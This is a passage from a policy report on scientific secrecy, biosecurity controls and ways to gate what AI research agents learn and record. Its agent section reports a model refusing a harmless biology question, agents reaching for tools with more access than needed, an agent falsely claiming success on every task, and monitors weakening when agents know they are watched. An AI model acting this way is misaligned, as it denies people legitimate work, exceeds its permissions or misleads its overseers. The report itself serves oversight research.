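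The other case is a powerful method for breaking ciphers that IBM engineers discovered in 1974. They were designing what became the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that banks and government offices used for decades. They strengthened their design against the method and, at the NSA's request, kept it secret. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the method in 1990. It worked much less well on the standard than on many other ciphers, and in 1994 one of the IBM engineers explained that they had designed the standard to resist it.

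| Secret | First known to | Worked out by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949, with help from spies | 4 years |
| Working hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 years |
| General design of a hydrogen bomb | United States, 1951 | Howard Morland, 1979 | 28 years |
| The RSA method | GCHQ, 1973 | MIT researchers, 1977 | 4 years |
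| The attack on ciphers | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 years |

The secret about the hydrogen bomb was kept from the public for decades but from a superpower for only a few years. Such secrecy may be useful if the main danger is a terrorist or a criminal, but much less so if it is a rival government. IBM's secret was probably the most worthwhile of the five because its engineers used the knowledge to fix the standard at once, though users of other ciphers remained exposed without knowing it.

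Five famous cases prove little about how long secrets usually last, especially since the table omits secrets that were successfully kept. The effect of secrecy is also hard to separate from that of other obstacles. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes large industrial plants, and treaties and inspections make it harder still. The Nth Country Experiment makes it difficult to credit secret designs with most of the limit on the spread of nuclear weapons. Software and cryptography have no obstacle comparable to the shortage of plutonium.

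### What secrecy cost

*Restricted Data* (2021), Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, traces the practice back to physicists who censored themselves before the government got involved. Their silence may have hindered German reactor research. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work well in a reactor. German physicists, who had tested impure graphite, rejected the material and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German project.

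But a halt in publication can also be a clue that secret research is under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission and that the leading researchers no longer appeared in them. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

After the war, officials deliberately released a good deal of information. The Smyth Report, which went on sale days after the bombing of Hiroshima, described the Manhattan Project in general terms. Its editors could include facts that were already widely known, that people could deduce, or that were no use for making bombs. This test sensibly avoids wasting effort on guarding what anyone can work out, but it relies on a good estimate of what that is. The estimate would need frequent revision if people had capable AI agents.

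The broadest official study of these costs came from the Moynihan Commission, which Congress set up in the 1990s under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its 1997 report found that about three million people in government and industry could classify information in some way. The direct cost of secrecy was about $5.6 billion in 1995. That includes expenses like guards, safes and background checks, but not the research that secrecy prevented or the mistakes it kept people from catching. The commission wanted to keep some secrecy, but argued that officials classified far too much and that people would respect secrecy more if there were less of it.

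Economists have tried to measure the lost research. During the Second World War the patent office put secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications and lifted most of them together when the war ended, so economists can compare inventions that stayed secret for different lengths of time. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) found that affected companies moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. The orders also made it harder to sell the inventions and to build on them. He also found, as ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) highlights, that later patents cited secret 1945 applications 15% more often than secret 1940 applications, which had typically stayed hidden for years longer.

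In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) studied the Invention Secrecy Act itself and found a larger effect. They matched secret inventions with similar ones that were never secret, and counted later patents that cited them or used similar language. Secrecy was associated with a large drop in follow-on inventions. By one estimate, an invention that stayed secret for five years received 45% fewer citations. The inventions did not catch up after the secrecy orders ended.

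These studies probably miss some of the benefits, because they count citations only in public patents, and engineers on secret projects may have used the inventions without citing anything. The comparisons are also imperfect, because technology changed between 1940 and 1945 and officials choose inventions for secrecy because they are unusual. Still, both studies point the same way. Gross also found that the wartime orders appear to have kept the technology out of public view, which hid it from the enemy but also from engineers at home who could have improved it.

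### How an AI agent differs from a cleared scientist

In some ways, compartments should work better on AI agents than on people, because a company can run an agent in isolation, whereas scientists at Los Alamos gossiped over dinner. But an agent that doesn't know what its work is for may, like the workers in Feynman's stories, do it badly or miss a hazard that anyone better informed would have noticed.

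A cleared scientist and an AI model differ most in how easily they can be copied. A government that gives one scientist a clearance has one person to watch. Fuchs had to pass on information piece by piece over several years, and each meeting with his contacts was a chance to catch him. A thief who copies a model's weights gets everything the model knows at once, and can then run thousands of copies.

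Agents are also much faster. The physicists at Livermore took two and a half years, whereas OpenAI's agents resolved Navier–Stokes in about 88 hours. The Invention Secrecy Act gives reviewers months to examine an application, and the system issued 356 new orders in its busiest recent year. Human inventors usually know when they have found something important, and they apply for patents because they want people to hear about it. An agent may record a dangerous result in a long log that nobody opens, and calling that result secret from birth has no practical effect until someone reads it.

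Nuclear research and AI also differ in ownership. Nuclear secrecy began under a government that owned the laboratories, the reactors and the plutonium, so it could enforce its rules on almost everyone who mattered. In cryptography, the government had no such monopoly and ended up relying on cooperation. Private companies own the most capable AI models, and they decide what to investigate and whom to tell. The legal definition of Restricted Data might be broad enough to cover a bomb design produced by a company's model, but no court has ruled on this, and the definition covers only nuclear information.

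Finally, human secrecy relies on promises and punishments. A cleared scientist signs an agreement and may go to prison for breaking it. An agent can't be a party to a contract or serve a sentence, so any penalty has to fall on its developer or the company that runs it, which may not know what the agent found. Developers can train an agent to keep confidences, but they would be relying on a tendency with no deterrent behind it. Unlike a security officer, they can test an agent with thousands of fake secrets before giving it a real one, though this is useful only if the agent behaves the same way when the secret is real.

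## What have controls on biological research and data achieved?

Nuclear secrecy developed inside government laboratories, but most biologists work in universities and companies and expect to publish what they find. Governments worried about dangerous biology have therefore looked for other ways to intervene.

| What the control gates | Main examples | When it applies | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
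| Whether anyone does the experiment | Funding pauses, reviews and bans | Before anyone knows the result | Learning gate |
| Whether a journal publishes the results | The H5N1 and botulinum cases | After the researchers know, before others do | Action check on the authors, learning gate for everyone else |
| Who gets the data | Biosecurity Data Levels, trusted research environments | When someone asks for the data | Learning gate |
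| Who can buy the materials | Screening of DNA orders | When someone acts on what they know | Action check |

Stopping an experiment is the most thorough of these controls, because there is then no result to leak. It is also the hardest to do well, because a reviewer has to judge the result before anyone has seen it.

### The H5N1 papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. That year two teams altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, led the other. The US government funded both teams.

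Fouchier announced his result at a conference in September 2011, before any journal had published it. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The press played up the remark. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel with no legal power over journals, what should be done with the papers.

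In December the board advised unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It wanted the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan under which authorised researchers would still have received everything.

American policy had no provision for such a plan. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* explains that under a 1985 directive, the results of basic research are either open or classified. Classifying the papers was impractical because the teams had done the work in unclassified laboratories. Export law was the only other tool, and the Dutch government tried to use it. In March 2012 the board considered revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of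 one paper and 12 to 6 for the other, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

Trying to keep the papers secret therefore delayed them by a few months and made them famous. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) warn that a late, public fight over secrecy shows bad actors which approaches experts fear most. They also found the underlying argument unresolved. Critics thought the teams had created a new risk and that publication would make it easier for someone to repeat the work. Defenders thought people who monitor bird flu needed to know which changes to look for.

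Flu researchers also restrained themselves. In January 2012 the leaders of both teams and dozens of colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They later extended the pause to a year and decided themselves when to end it.

### The botulinum sequence

In 2013 a research team reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. The researchers asked to publish without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed yet.

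This seemed a good case for secrecy. A genetic sequence is a clear example of a data hazard. Before publication, the authors volunteered to withhold it, so there was no public fight.

But withholding the sequence also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment, and made it harder to find out that the danger was smaller than reported. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, they found that the sequence was less unusual than the original team had reported and that antitoxins did work.

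The same could happen to an AI agent's findings. If a company restricts access to a report of a severe weakness, few people can check whether the weakness is real, and the company may spend years protecting a false finding.

Lewis and colleagues would have favoured at least limited disclosure here. They thought the worst realistic outcome was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, and that faster checking and treatment mattered more than secrecy. They judged the mousepox result more harshly because its worst case was a smallpox virus that could defeat the vaccine.

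### Deciding which experiments to fund

The H5N1 dispute showed that the United States had no general policy on making pathogens more dangerous. Soon after the board's second vote, the government issued one for research it funded. Officials would closely review any proposal that involved one of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and was likely to have one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. The policy would have covered the H5N1 work, but it missed dangerous research that fell outside its lists. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) judged that the "dual use" label had failed to clearly identify which research needed extra scrutiny.

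Accidents then changed the debate. In 2014 leading government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these incidents involved deliberately enhanced viruses, but in October the government stopped funding experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

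The pause ended for the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), in December 2017, when the department adopted a system for reviewing such proposals. The pause remained in force for other agencies, which never set up an equivalent system. The new system replaced the list of pathogens with a test based on an experiment's likely result. A proposal needed high-level review if the experiment was likely to produce a pathogen that could both spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill.

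Reviewers then considered eight criteria. Epstein thinks the most important was that the new pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic. He calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would almost certainly never arise on its own, studying it does little to protect anyone, and the main way it could start a pandemic is by escaping from the laboratory that made it.

In seven years the department reviewed only four proposals, which surprised people who had helped to write the policy. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of the third and rejected the fourth. In a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Several of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. Unless this explains the difference, most of the research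 that the policy was meant to catch never reached the reviewers.

A May 2024 policy merged the rules on dual-use research with those on potential pandemic pathogens. It still required the benefits to justify the risks but left out the No Blue Sky principle, an omission Epstein regards as serious.

### From the order of May 2025 to the end of 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more dangerous, and to replace the 2024 policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices that put the order into effect in May and June 2025. The government suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese-language article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that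 some of the suspended work was on antibodies.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on July 20. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the recreation of an extinct pathogen. The policy applies to all pathogens. Its definition of serious harm can include an information hazard, so a result may count as dangerous because of what people could learn from it.

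Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes can still get funding after a single independent board has checked that it falls outside the ban. Researchers must assess their own proposals and declare the result in writing. The board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a proposal needs no review, which could help catch proposals that would otherwise never reach a reviewer.

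The assessment continues after the work has started. If a project may have crossed the threshold, the lead researcher has to stop work immediately and report it within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognise and report an unexpected result can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The rule therefore covers accidental discoveries, which are also the hard case in overseeing AI agents.

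The ban does not apply to most work done purely on a computer, even if it involves designing new biological agents. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration chose to have a group of agencies monitor the use of AI in biology instead of banning funds for it. If an AI agent designed a more dangerous virus, the ban would therefore usually not apply until someone proposed to make it. The policy could then stop the experiment, but the design would already exist.

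As of December 2026 the change is still under way. Under the policy, agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance to research institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies' guidance and the new review system are in place. The ban does not cover private research, because extending it would take further legal action. However, institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report any such work funded by others.

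Scientists' reactions were mixed. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, said that shutting down such broad categories of work would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The policy says it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products, but researchers who are unsure what is banned may still avoid the subject.

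Such avoidance limits research even under narrower rules. *Biosafety and biosecurity for Burkholderia pseudomallei and Burkholderia mallei* quotes a review which found that dual-use concerns prevent scientists from inducing drug resistance in one of these bacteria in the laboratory. That makes it harder to learn how resistance arises in patients.

### Five levels for data

Rules on experiments do little about data that already exist or that come from permitted work. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) proposes controlling some of these data directly, so that fewer people could use them to train dangerous AI models. It sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much the data might add to such a model's abilities.

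| Level | Data | Access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed | Logs, download limits, alerts for unusual use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new hosts, persist in the environment or escape detection | Users with accredited identities | Also hardware keys and hidden watermarks |
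| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use | Also a trusted research environment and decoy records |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than natural strains | Screening in advance | Also facial recognition and a fuller record of where data came from |

The lower levels mostly cover what a virus is made of, and the higher ones cover what it does. Bloomfield and colleagues think data on what a virus does are more useful to a dangerous model, because a virus's behavior in a living body is hard to predict from its genome alone. If they are right, these data are also harder to rediscover than most secrets in this report. An agent can find a flaw in software or a weakness in cryptography by reasoning, but someone has to run laboratory experiments to measure how a virus behaves.

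The evidence for the proposal comes largely from filtered models such as ESM3 and Evo 2. Later protein experiments by Maiwald, who co-wrote the proposal, gave it some support but also showed how little fine-tuning on mostly public sequences is needed to restore the missing ability. New controls at level 1 might therefore achieve very little.

### Bringing the researcher to the data

For levels 3 and 4, the proposal relies on trusted research environments, which medical researchers already use. With OpenSAFELY in England, for example, researchers submit code that runs on health records, and staff check the results before releasing them.

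A trained AI model is much harder to check than a table of averages, so Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid users to export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Users could export other models after safety tests. Researchers would have to use the restricted models inside the environment, which would protect the data but make the models much less convenient.

The environments would also need secure computers powerful enough to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and that the existing medical sites have not shown that the approach works for large training runs. They want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

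They would have an independent Pathogen Data Board write the rules, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Scientists would classify their data before collecting any, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. The board would handle the most worrying cases itself. Unlike the funding rules, these rules would apply to every scientist, whoever funded the work. If Congress were slow to act, NIH could start with rules for the researchers it funds.

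### Objections to controlling data

Much of the relevant data is already public, and nobody can withdraw it. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and propose restricting only new data. Their scheme can't undo existing risks, but it could keep the best future measurements away from people who would misuse them. How much this would help depends on how quickly old data become less useful, which nobody has measured.

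Another objection is that scientists need to share data quickly during an outbreak. The proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Lifting them would help once officials have recognised the emergency, but the first scientists to suspect one would still have to ask for access. It would also release the data while many people are paying attention, and restricting it again afterwards would have little effect.

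Researchers also have reason to fear delay. NIH already screens requests for people's genetic data, and Bloomfield and colleagues report complaints that its committees can take months, make decisions that seem arbitrary and offer little chance of appeal. They propose guaranteed deadlines and an independent appeals body. They also want objective definitions, based on criteria such as viral family and quantity of data, so that scientists spend less time arguing about what the rules mean.

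The most serious doubt about the levels is that the data at levels 3 and 4 will matter less than the proposal assumes if larger models can infer behaviour from sequences in general. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels hypotheses to test, and say the framework would need revision if larger models had this general ability. They also concede that the system can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts something similar, since data cross borders easily.

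### Screening DNA orders

Biologists who need a particular gene usually order the DNA from a company that makes it. Before filling an order, a careful supplier compares the sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. This screening is a check on an action, so it works the same way however the customer got the sequence.

DNA screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Private organisations developed screening software over the next few years. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone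 else?*, these suppliers must screen all but the shortest orders, verify their customers, report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the screening software, replacing a system in which companies vouched for themselves.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New ones will have to block any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use. The whole policy will be in force by October 2027.

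Biosecurity experts welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA but listed several gaps. In the Chinese news article *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about customers who split their purchases among suppliers so that no single company sees what they are assembling. The museum documents that are harmless separately present the same problem. Gronvall points out that the rules do not cover machines already in use or other ways of altering a pathogen. Private buyers are also exempt, although two bills in Congress could change that. NIST may not get enough money to do all this work.

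Screening coverage outside the United States is uneven. Many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, have no legal duty to screen, according to *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may spread anyway, because foreign suppliers will want to sell to American customers.

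Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that outsiders should not be able to tell which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. A public ranking of suppliers would encourage the weak ones to improve, but it would also draw malicious buyers' attention to them.

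### A test with AI-designed proteins

Researchers from Microsoft and elsewhere tested this action check against AI-generated designs in a study published in *Science* in 2025. Even after a patch, the screening software missed about 3% of the designs that looked most likely to function.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, started the project in 2023, before anyone was known to have exploited the weakness. The team used AI tools to rewrite the sequence of a known toxin thousands of times while trying to preserve the parts that make it work. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence. Software that looks for familiar wording can miss a paraphrase. The team tested suppliers' screening systems with the rewritten sequences but did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

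The researchers then had to decide whom to tell. They reasoned that withholding the finding from people who could repeat the experiment within hours would achieve little, and that those people might help with the repair. For everyone else, they followed the practice of software companies, which fix a flaw before announcing it. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes how they spent ten months working confidentially on a repair and distributing it to DNA suppliers.

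When the researchers published, they put their most sensitive data and code into tiers, with stricter conditions for the more hazardous material. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, reviews requests and decides who gets access. The advisory board had wanted something similar for the H5N1 papers in 2011, but nobody had set up a way to do it. Tiered access also avoids some of the trouble in the botulinum case, because other specialists can check the work without it being made public. But it depends on the reviewers recognising bad applicants, and approved users can still leak what they receive.

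The repair is unlikely to be permanent. Better design tools may produce proteins that the new software misses, so its makers will have to keep testing and updating it. A few software developers can manage that, and it is much easier than trying to withdraw protein design tools that biologists around the world already use.

### What the record shows about judging experiments in advance

Of the controls in this section, DNA screening has the strongest evidence behind it, because researchers tested it, found a weakness and measured the improvement after it was fixed. But that evidence is about detection in a trial, not how many attacks screening has prevented. The novice laboratory trial doesn't help estimate that number, because it supplied the materials. Trusted research environments have a good record of letting people study medical data, but not yet of containing dangerous AI models. The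 Biosecurity Data Levels are untested.

The funding pauses clearly stopped some research. Nobody knows whether they made a pandemic less likely, because prevented accidents can't be observed and some of the work may have moved to other funders. The 2017 review system affected the four proposals it considered, but the survey suggests that a written policy was not enough to bring the risky projects to its reviewers.

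All of the funding rules depend on predicting an experiment's outcome. Some researchers object that if they could predict a new pathogen's properties, they wouldn't need to make it. Epstein replies that reviewers have to make reasonable guesses, because they must decide whether an experiment should be done before anyone knows its result. Under the 2026 policy, the test is whether experts in the field would expect the outcome with more than a trivial likelihood. This is clearer than testing whether the outcome is possible, but people can still disagree about the answer.

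Such guesses are easiest when the researchers are aiming at the dangerous outcome. A reviewer reading a plan to test whether H5N1 could spread between mammals would have seen the risk at once. The mousepox team had a different aim, and only someone who knew the right earlier work could have predicted its result. The botulinum researchers already had their result and still overestimated the danger. Lewis and colleagues suggest asking how much a finding would add to what is already available, and whether it supplies the hardest missing piece of a dangerous project. These questions are useful, but answering them requires a reviewer who knows the other pieces.

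Reviewers can also let work proceed until it reaches a limit they set in advance. NIH did this when it funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It decided that the project did not need special review, but required the laboratory to stop and report if any modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. A numerical limit like this is easier to apply than a forecast, and a similar rule could be used to stop an AI agent. But it works only if someone takes the measurement and reports it honestly, and the researchers already know what they have made by the time the work stops.

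## How could a research agent's learning be gated, and when would it be worth the cost?

A research agent, much like a human scientist, chooses a question, runs experiments, keeps notes and reports what it found. Its developer may then train the next model on the record of that work. Oversight could gate any of these steps.

Suppose a manufacturer asks an agent to find out why its electronic door locks fail in cold weather. Hotels and hospitals have installed two million of them. Nobody knows yet that a lock cooled in a certain way opens without a key.

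| Stage | A possible gate | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | A person approves the agent's plan and any change to it | A dangerous answer to a harmless question |
| Experiments | The agent must stop if a lock opens without a key | Any danger that nobody set a limit for |
| Notes and memory | New notes stay in quarantine until a reviewer clears them | Notes that are dangerous only in combination |
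| Training on the results | The developer leaves flagged sessions out of the training data | Sessions that nobody flagged |
| Release | Security staff read the report before anyone else does | Anything that leaked earlier |

### Questions and experiments

Only a gate on questions or experiments can prevent the finding altogether. OpenAI's reported order to stay away from problems that might break cryptography is a gate on questions. People usually choose an agent's main question, but the agent chooses hundreds of smaller ones as it works, such as which part of the lock to cool first, and nobody could approve them all. A reviewer could instead approve the plan, and the agent could ask again before moving from testing the battery to testing the latch.

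This kind of gate also stops harmless work. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models about a method for removing human DNA from patients' samples to make the microbes in them easier to identify. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but its predecessor and four open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist scored the best open-weight answers at 85%, and one of those cost five cents and took under four minutes. The refusal therefore kept no information from anyone, though this was a single question chosen by someone already annoyed by refusals.

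The manufacturer can set limits on experiments in advance, as NIH did for virus growth in Wuhan. It can also restrict the agent's tools. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which agents routinely picked tools with more access when more limited ones would have done the job. Withholding a powerful tool is therefore safer than telling the agent not to use it.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026), every output from this research app carries a history of how it was made. A reviewer could use that history to trace a dangerous result to the test that produced it and look for other sessions that ran the same test. But the history can't prevent a dangerous result, and anyone who reads it may be able to repeat the work.

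### Notes, training and release

An agent that learns from experience usually generates several possible updates to its memory and keeps the most useful. Chen and colleagues' formal model gives each candidate update a usefulness score and a separate condition for safety and authorisation. The system then commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the update. They warn that the agent may not have permission to reuse a useful update widely. A gate on memory would enforce the authorisation condition before the system commits anything.

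They also separate permission to store a note from permission to use it in later decisions. The lock agent could file a note about the latch where security staff can find it, but other agents couldn't load it when planning their own work.

The system would have to check notes again when an agent reuses them, because notes that seem harmless separately could be dangerous together. One note might record that cold weakens a spring in the latch, and another that the motor resets when the voltage drops. Both would help an engineer repair the lock, but an agent that read them together might work out how to open it. Ding and colleagues found no current memory store that checks notes again on reuse. They were worried about outdated lessons, but a check for danger would have to happen at the same moment.

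Before training on an agent's sessions, a developer could hold the records back for a few months and leave out any session found in that time to contain something dangerous. The delay would mean that the next model learned from older work. Some records are never used for training anyway. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* says that by default the company doesn't train on data from its free programme for academic researchers. Whatever its purpose, that policy also keeps accidental discoveries from those sessions out of the model's weights.

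A gate on release lets the reviewer examine an actual result. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) discusses Anthropic's lattice papers, which the company shared privately before publishing, and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. The lock manufacturer could similarly tell hospitals first and give them time to fit a second bolt.

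### A rule to stop and report

No gate on questions will catch every danger, so an agent also needs a rule for what to do when it finds something alarming. For the lock agent, the rule might have these steps:

1. Stop the line of work that led to the finding, including any test that would confirm it.
2. Keep the finding out of shared notes and ordinary reports.
3. Tell a named person what kind of finding it is and how serious it looks, without the details.
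4. Seal the session so that only this person can open it.
5. If the person hasn't decided what to do by a fixed deadline, alert somebody more senior.

The US policy on high-risk biology already requires human researchers to stop and report within 24 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar with the cryptographic weaknesses, but they haven't said whether a person or a model first recognised the danger.

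The rule works only if the agent recognises a dangerous finding, and there is reason to doubt that it would. Ding and colleagues describe an audit of several models whose refusals on biological subjects depended more on how illegal or notorious a subject was than on how hazardous it was. Small changes in the format of a request could also change whether the models refused. An agent like this might stop at a history of anthrax but continue past the door lock. Ding and colleagues also cite work in which models often failed to withhold an answer when they were most uncertain.

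A company could have a separate model watch the session, but in one study that Ding and colleagues describe, monitors became less reliable when the agent knew that something was watching it. Sending selected cases to people recovered much of the lost reliability.

The agent may also be wrong about what it has found. In another test, an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, and none of the claims held up. If the lock agent reports a way to open two million doors, somebody will have to check the claim and will learn the method by doing so.

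Stopping one agent may not be enough either. If ten copies are working on the locks, the others may reach the same result an hour later. Telling them which subject to avoid would point them towards it, so the manufacturer would do better to pause the whole project until someone has read the report.

### Judging a result before anyone knows it

A reviewer who acts before an experiment has to guess what it will show. If the reviewer waits for the result, they have to learn it to judge it, so dangerous knowledge reaches one more person even if they decide that nobody should have it. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a similar problem in selling information. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free.

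Reviewers can partly avoid this by judging the kind of result instead of its content. For the lock project, they could ask whether any plausible result would help someone open a door. But that is true of almost any serious research on locks, so a strict reviewer would stop most of it.

Alternatively, a separate model could read the finding in a closed session and return only one of three verdicts: release, hold or escalate. A choice among three options carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, far too little to describe how to open the lock. The model's context disappears when the session ends. However, the model must know enough about locks to recognise the danger, and nobody can check its verdict without reading the finding. A thief who sees a "hold" verdict also learns which file to steal. And at least one engineer has to know what is wrong with the locks if the manufacturer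 is to repair them.

If a reviewer cancels the lock project, nobody learns whether it would have turned up anything dangerous, so nobody can check whether the decision was right. The manufacturer could let a small random sample of cancelled projects continue under tight security to estimate how often reviewers cancel harmless ones. But this would sometimes produce the knowledge that the gate was meant to prevent.

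### A model of costs and benefits

A simple model shows what a gate's value depends on. It considers one project at a time and uses seven quantities:

- p is the chance that the project produces a dangerous finding.
- r is the share of those findings that the gate prevents.
- q is the chance that a finding escapes the checks on the agent's actions.
- H is the harm if it escapes.
- D is the defensive value of knowing it, for example because someone can repair the weakness.
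- f is the share of projects that the gate wrongly stops.
- B is the value of one of those projects.

Without a gate, a dangerous finding causes an expected harm of q·H and brings a benefit of D. The gate prevents some of these findings, so it avoids the harm but loses the benefit. It pays when

p·r·(q·H − D) > f·B

Solving for q gives

q > D/H + f·B/(p·r·H)

In an invented example, one project in 1,000 produces a dangerous finding, and the gate prevents 60% of these findings. Each dangerous finding would do $10 billion of harm if it escaped, but knowing about it is worth $100 million to defenders. The gate also wrongly stops 5% of projects, each worth $1 million. The first term is then 1% and the second about 0.8%, so the gate is worth its cost only if more than about 1.8% of dangerous findings would escape the action checks.

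In 100,000 such projects, the gate would prevent 60 dangerous findings and wrongly stop 5,000 projects, or about 83 for every finding prevented. The gate can still be worthwhile because the harm from one dangerous finding is 10,000 times the value of a project.

| Change to the invented numbers | The gate pays if q is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| Knowing has no defensive value | 0.8% |
| Knowing is worth $1 billion to defenders | 10.8% |
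| The gate wrongly stops 20% of projects | 4.3% |
| Dangerous findings are ten times rarer | 9.3% |
| An escaped finding does $1 billion of harm | 18.3% |
| An escaped finding does $100 million of harm | It never pays |

Making the gate cheaper helps only up to a point. If it interrupts a project for a day, at a cost of $10,000, instead of cancelling it, the threshold falls to about 1% and no further, because the gate still prevents defenders from using the finding. Stopping and reporting has an advantage here because someone on the defending side learns of the danger.

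If q is set at 5.7%, the share of artificial attempts to send out sensitive data that Anthropic's classifier missed in tests, and the other numbers stay the same, the gate would be worth $282,000 per project and cost $50,000. But H has to be the average harm from an escaped finding, and most escaped findings may never reach anyone who would misuse them. If only one in 100 led to a $10 billion disaster, the average would be $100 million, and the gate would not be worth its cost at any value of q.

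H should also exclude harm that would have happened anyway. If attackers have an even chance of soon finding the same thing themselves, the gate prevents only half the expected harm, and the threshold doubles to about 3.7%. The threshold may rise further, because a warning helps defenders more when an attack is likely.

Nobody has measured p for ordinary research tasks, and the table shows how much depends on it. The model also treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equivalent to a certain small loss, though many people would pay extra to avoid an irreversible disaster. And it adds up costs and benefits for everyone, although the company that runs the gate pays for the stopped projects and the public suffers most of the harm. A company may therefore reject a gate that would be worthwhile for society.

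### Would the knowledge help attackers or defenders?

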